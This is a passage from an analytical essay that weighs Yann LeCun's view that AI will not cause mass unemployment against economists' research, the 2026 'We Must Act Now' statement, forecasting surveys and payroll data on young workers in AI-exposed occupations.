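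McAfee and Brynjolfsson also co-founded Workhelix, which advises businesses on where to use AI. By LeCun's standard, readers should take that interest into account, though it is far smaller than Amodei's.

### Aghion: who gains when a firm automates?

Aghion's theory of growth centres on creative destruction, in which each innovation makes money for its inventor by making an older product or business obsolete. Job losses and new jobs in the winning firms are both a normal part of this process.

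Aghion's evidence on automation is the most encouraging from the five economists. In *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2020) followed French manufacturers from 1994 to 2015. When a plant increased its automation by 1%, its employment rose by about 0.28%, and even unskilled industrial workers benefited. Automation cut costs, so firms lowered their prices and sold more. At the industry level, however, employment rose only in industries that faced foreign competition, which suggests that French plants were partly taking work from rivals abroad.

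Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo reached a gloomier conclusion from French data in *Competing with Robots* (2020). Only 598 of some 55,000 manufacturers adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. Those firms hired more people, but their competitors shrank, and employment across the industries concerned fell. The studies measured automation differently. They agree about its effect on the firms that automate but disagree about its effect on everyone else, which is what matters for LeCun's claim. Hiring at a law firm that buys AI is weak evidence about legal jobs in general if its clients came from firms that are now laying people off.

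The two laureates are even further apart on AI and growth. In *AI and Growth* (2024), Aghion and Simon Bunel first assumed that AI would resemble electricity and the digital boom of the 1990s, and estimated that it would add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth. They then put their own reading of the evidence into Acemoglu's formula and got about 0.7 points. Acemoglu got about 0.07 from the same formula, a tenth as much.

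### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026 Brynjolfsson released a statement called "We Must Act Now" with three other economists: Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia (then on leave at Anthropic), and Tom Cunningham of METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed it by the launch, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Within days it had almost 2,000 signatures.

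The statement is only 88 words long, and Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* prints it in full. It makes three claims:

1. Within ten years, AI may become "radically more powerful".
2. This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The risks include "large-scale job displacement", but living standards could also rise a great deal.
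3. Economists, governments and the technology industry should start now to study these effects and build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

Brynjolfsson told the New York Times that there had been "a notable change in the profession". The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see where AI is taking the economy* reports that Acemoglu and his fellow laureate Simon Johnson, who had long played down fears about AI and jobs, signed. Acemoglu still doubted that AI would move as fast as its promoters claim. But he said if it did to office work what robots had done to factories, only faster, the result "would be really disruptive".

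Meanwhile, AI executives were becoming less alarmed. The weekend before the launch, Sam Altman said he was "pretty sure" that AI had so far created more jobs than it had destroyed, according to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn*. LeCun's advice in April assumed that executives were alarmed and economists were calm, but that contrast was much weaker three months later.

The statement proposes no policies. Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist, told Guggenheim it was "too weak" but signed it anyway. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution thought it was too strong, because policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine.

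Acemoglu signed because he wants to change AI's direction. He considers the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to be, in effect, "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work." In October he added that democratic institutions, and not experts alone, should choose AI's direction. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) reprints the posts. LeCun's request that people trust economists' predictions is compatible with this, but Acemoglu argues that the effect on jobs is partly a political choice, so no economist can simply predict it.

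### Who signed?

Brynjolfsson and Acemoglu both gave quotations for the launch. MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reports that the centre's co-directors signed, and Autor is one of them. At least three of the five economists LeCun named were therefore involved.

It is unclear whether Aghion and McAfee signed. Press reports of the launch name many signatories but neither of them. Ethier (2026), in *Dozens Of B-School Profs Warn*, found four professors from MIT's business school on the list, and McAfee was not among them. But he is a research scientist there, so a count of professors would have left him out even if he had signed. Either man could also have signed later.

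The Next Web and Silicon Canals both list LeCun as a signatory, along with Bengio. In April, LeCun had told people not to listen to Bengio about jobs. Neither outlet reports any explanation from LeCun.

### Can LeCun's argument survive the statement?

The statement doesn't commit its signatories to Amodei's numbers. It uses "may" and "could", gives no figure for unemployment, and treats job displacement as a risk. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of mass job losses could honestly sign it, and so could someone who expects most displaced workers to find new jobs. The statement also doesn't undermine LeCun's advice about whom to trust. He was following that advice if he signed because economists he respects had become worried.

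The statement is much harder to reconcile with his view that AI is "just another set of tools". A technology that might change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time, would be unprecedented. LeCun could answer that this possibility is remote, but "never" excludes even remote possibilities.

The speed of job losses matters because new work takes time to appear. In the earlier example, 20 jobs disappeared and 18 came back. Suppose the 18 return at a steady rate over 12 years. If the 20 also disappear steadily over 12 years, the shortfall never exceeds 2 jobs. If they all disappear within the first 4 years, it reaches 14.

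| Years since the start | Jobs missing if losses take 12 years | Jobs missing if losses take 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7 | 14 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 8 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 |

The two cases have the same outcome in the end, so a historian might say that technology had once again not caused permanent unemployment. But the two cases would be very different for people looking for work in year 4. Korinek made a similar point at the launch, saying that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt but "AI may give us only a few years".

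LeCun's own expertise bears on only one of the three claims, the forecast that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. He can accept it and still think large language models are a dead end, since he hopes world models will succeed where they fail. But office workers would face the same competition whichever design succeeded, so if LeCun's company builds the machines he is promising, Amodei's worry about jobs will apply to them too.

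## Do forecasts and labour data bear him out?

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and AI experts the same questions and found that their forecasts were close, so LeCun's advice about whom to trust matters less than it would if they disagreed. Neither group expects mass unemployment, and American data show no sign of it so far. The data do show young people struggling to get started in the occupations where AI can do the most, which Amodei warned about and LeCun's replies don't address.

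### The same questions for both groups

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 forecasters with highly accurate records, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average to complete.

Respondents first forecast AI's capabilities in 2030 by choosing among three scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it outperforms every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer service agent, and surpasses people at most other mental and physical tasks. AI counted as able to do a task only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person.

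They then forecast the American economy, first all things considered and then assuming each scenario came true. These are the median answers. Growth is the annual average over five years, and participation is the labour force participation rate, which was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

| Group | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 | Growth, 2050, if AI progress is rapid | Participation, 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
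|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 61.0% | 58.3% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 61.1% | 60.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| Accurate forecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 62.0% | 58.2% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 62.0% | 60.0% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

Economists and AI experts give almost the same forecasts for 2030. For 2050, economists expect lower labour force participation than AI experts do, so someone who took LeCun's advice would be slightly more worried about work. The two groups differ most clearly on economic growth if AI progress is rapid. On average, they agree about the technology itself, with economists giving the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined chance of 61% and AI experts giving them 62%.

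The economists expect AI to be impressive but the economy to remain fairly ordinary, mainly because new technologies spread slowly. Many pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and LeCun makes the same argument.

The forecasts also support LeCun on unemployment. The median economist expects a rate of 5% in 2030, or 6% if AI progress is rapid, well below the 10–20% in Amodei's forecast. AI experts forecast at most 8%, for 2050 after rapid progress. The median economist doesn't expect office work to collapse either. Even in the rapid scenario, white-collar jobs still employ about a fifth of the labour force, though that figure doesn't separate junior from senior workers.

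But the unemployment rate can miss a fall in employment because it leaves out people who stop looking for work. In the economists' rapid scenario for 2050, 55 of every 100 adults are in the labour force and 6% of those are unemployed, so about 52 have jobs, compared with about 59 today. LeCun could be right that there was no mass unemployment even though far fewer people were working. Some of that fall would happen anyway as the population ages, but Karger and colleagues attribute roughly 4 percentage points of it, or about 10 million people, to AI.

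The economists were also very unsure how far participation would fall under rapid progress. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, gives a range of 45.5% to 61% for 2050. These are the median 10th and 90th percentiles, so a typical economist saw a one-in-ten chance of participation below 45.5% in that scenario. At that level, tens of millions of people would have left the workforce. The economists gave rapid progress itself only a 14% chance, which makes this outcome even less likely overall, but they didn't rule it out.

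Only about 3% of the experts invited completed the survey, and just two of the 69 economists came from the group the researchers had picked for being well known. The shortage of well-known economists matters for LeCun's argument because the five he recommends are all prominent. The AI experts may also be unrepresentative, because people who expect upheaval within two years might not spend eight hours on a questionnaire about 2050.

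### Do they disagree about AI or about economics?

Tom Cunningham, one of the four economists who launched "We Must Act Now", argued in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues concluded the opposite.

They pooled the economists' forecasts and split the total variance, a measure of how spread out the forecasts are, according to where it came from. For participation in 2050, the shares were:

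- 57% from each economist's own uncertainty about what would happen at a given level of AI capability
- 40% from economists disagreeing with each other about what would happen at that level
- 3.5% from each economist's uncertainty about which level AI would reach
- 0.2% from economists disagreeing with each other about which level AI would reach

The last figure is tiny even though the economists disagreed a good deal about AI capability. The middle half of them put the chance of slow progress between 17% and 60%, and the chance of rapid progress between 6.7% and 20%. But they forecast participation in 2050 to be about 4 points lower in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, so raising the chance of rapid progress from 6.7% to 20% lowers expected participation by only about half a point.

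The 40% probably overstates the disagreement about economics. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, so anyone forecasting 2050 has to guess at twenty more years of progress. Two economists who both assume rapid progress until 2030 may expect very different AI in 2050, and the calculation counts that as a disagreement about economics. It also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement about which of those is likelier the same way. The forecasts for 2030 don't have the first problem, and disagreement about effects still accounts for more of the variance in participation (about 12%) than disagreement about capability does (0.2%).

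This partly supports LeCun, because if most of the argument is about how quickly firms adopt AI and how many new jobs appear, economists are the right people to debate it. But they still disagree, so the advice to listen to economists doesn't tell anyone what to expect. The finding also does little to resolve his quarrel with Amodei, who is far more confident of rapid progress than these economists are and so disagrees with them about AI progress as well.

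These forecasts record beliefs, and the Forecasting Research Institute points out that it will take time to learn whose predictions were accurate. Karger and colleagues suspect that respondents may have stuck too closely to the historical charts in the survey. In February 2026 a separate panel gave rapid AI progress a higher chance, but its economic forecasts were hardly different. Its members may have had good reason to think that adoption would be slow whatever AI could do, or they may not have worked out the economic consequences of their new view of AI.

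The Wall Street Journal surveyed a smaller and more eminent group in June 2026. Of 16 economists, eight expected AI to cause no net change in the number of jobs, five expected net losses and three expected net growth, according to Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet*. MIT's *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (2026) names Acemoglu and Autor among the 16. Eleven of them therefore expected no overall loss, as LeCun does. But the other five did expect one, so his 2023 phrase "no economist" does not fit this group.

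### Is AI already costing people jobs?

Most studies of AI's effect on jobs sort occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of the work AI could do or assist with. Researchers then compare employment trends in more and less exposed occupations, because high exposure alone doesn't show that jobs have disappeared.

Unemployment has risen more in those occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, according to *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland in November. Workers there are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing jobs any faster than other workers.

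Two papers from September seem to conflict on how AI has affected recent graduates. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among the most exposed new graduates and that their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no unusual rise in unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026, compared with the previous four summers, older graduates and young people without degrees. They still found no significant increase when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking.

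Both can be right, because a computing graduate who settles for shop work counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's figures but has lost a lot of income. Their comparison also covers all recent graduates, so trouble in the most exposed subjects could be hard to see.

### The payroll study

The best-known evidence comes from a study co-written by Erik Brynjolfsson, one of LeCun's five economists. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors first published the study in August 2025 and updated it a year later.

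They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure of 19% is the gap between the two sets of groups. If both started at 100, the exposed jobs are now at 89, which is 19% less than the 110 for the rest. The gap was 15% in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

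Young workers' employment in jobs exposed to AI has lagged behind that in the least exposed jobs because of hiring, not dismissals. The rate at which they leave exposed jobs has fallen at least as much as in the least exposed ones. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly work alongside it. High interest rates or the end of remote work would not obviously produce this pattern.

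Education is the most serious complication. Before any adjustment, young workers' employment fell by about 18% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed fifth. The fall is about 9% when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation. When they also adjust for interest rates and remote work, it is 8%, and they can no longer rule out chance. Something other than AI may be hurting graduate jobs, or AI may be taking over the work that degrees prepare people for, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect they are trying to measure.

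Another problem is that employment in more and less exposed occupations was already diverging at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which is updated monthly, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 with the fullest set of adjustments, and earlier declines probably had other causes. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add in their summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that the estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on how they set up the calculation.

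The economics blogger Noah Smith was suspicious of the first version for a different reason. In Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again*, he asked why a software company that needed fewer engineers would turn away 22-year-olds and hire more 40-year-olds. He also expected wages to fall if demand for these workers had dropped, but wages hadn't fallen. He later added a possible explanation from the economist Joshua Gans, that AI substitutes for what people learn in formal education but complements experience. The update supports this explanation, since young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on written, teachable knowledge, while experienced workers gained in those that rely on practice. Smith's objection about wages still stands, at least for base pay.

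Evidence from individual firms is mixed. *AI and Labor Markets* (Chandar, 2025) describes a Danish study that found no difference in entry-level hiring between firms that had adopted AI and firms that hadn't, and an American study that found employment of young workers falling at firms that adopt it. AI is probably contributing to the gap, but nobody has shown how much.

Even if AI explains the whole gap, the losses are well short of Amodei's forecast that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear within five years. The gap has widened by 4 points in 11 months. At that pace, it would reach about 36% in May 2030, when his forecast period ends. Faster progress in AI could change the pace, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues decline to predict whether the gap will grow, stabilise or reverse.

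### Why the national figures barely move

Drawing on 18 months of the company's research, Anthropic's Peter McCrory found in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. Unemployment had not worsened for workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate, compared with workers in less exposed jobs. He doesn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. But Lichtenberg reports that McCrory, too, saw weaker hiring of young people in exposed occupations.

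McCrory's result is hard to reconcile with Kaymak's. They may differ because Kaymak sorted occupations by what AI can do, while McCrory sorted them by what people use Claude for. McCrory's method also misses unemployed graduates who have never had a job, because official statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job.

A month earlier the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, had reported that the mix of occupations was "not yet changing in ways that clearly align" with AI's arrival. It found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment, according to Platformer. That is good evidence against a general upheaval. But the occupational mix can't show whether beginners are missing out on jobs, because a firm that hires an experienced programmer instead of a beginner employs the same number of programmers either way.

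The payroll study found no widespread job losses because the losses fell on a small group. Of every 1,000 workers in the ADP sample in November 2022, about 74 were aged 22 to 25, and about 42 of those were in the two most exposed groups. An 11% fall removed about 5 of those 42 jobs, while young people in the other occupations gained about 3. Employment in the whole sample grew by 6%, so the 1,000 jobs became 1,060.

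Even if each of the 5 missing jobs left someone unemployed, the unemployment rate would rise by only about half a percentage point, and some of those people will have found other work or stayed in education. LeCun can therefore be right about the national total even if a 23-year-old who wants to be a programmer has good reason to worry. The total would change much only if the losses spread to older workers, who hold more than nine in ten of the jobs.

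### An economist on his own profession

Furman told Axios in October 2026 that if he had to choose between 20 of the staff at the White House Council of Economic Advisers and today's AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems". He developed that remark into the claim that about ten people with AI could do most of the work of his 35 staff at the council.

The best evidence in his essay, published on 1 November, is his own first job, as a junior member of the council's staff under President Clinton. He tracked economic data, wrote short memos and helped with speeches for Joseph Stiglitz and Janet Yellen. He writes that AI under their direction could do 95% of that work, and that the rest was errands. AI couldn't replace him as chair, because a chair spends the day briefing the president, testifying to Congress and persuading people in meetings. He insists that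 the difference has nothing to do with talent. Junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House office, have similar backgrounds but are safer because they run meetings and build coalitions. He doubts that measures of AI exposure capture such differences.

This is one person's judgement, and Furman himself warns that the essay contains almost no data. It may help explain why the payroll study finds losses among beginners and not their managers. He also says he would not be the person he is without that first job and the mentoring that came with it. If beginners now miss that experience, employment figures won't show the harm for years.

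Furman was angry with himself after the hostile reaction to his Axios comment because he had picked an example so provocative that it closed off the conversation. The reaction also made him sad because he thinks "unrealistic denials of risks" get in the way of facing them. He attributes part of the disagreement to people's different ideas of what AI can already do, and says he still hears complaints about hallucinations that were fair a year or two ago.
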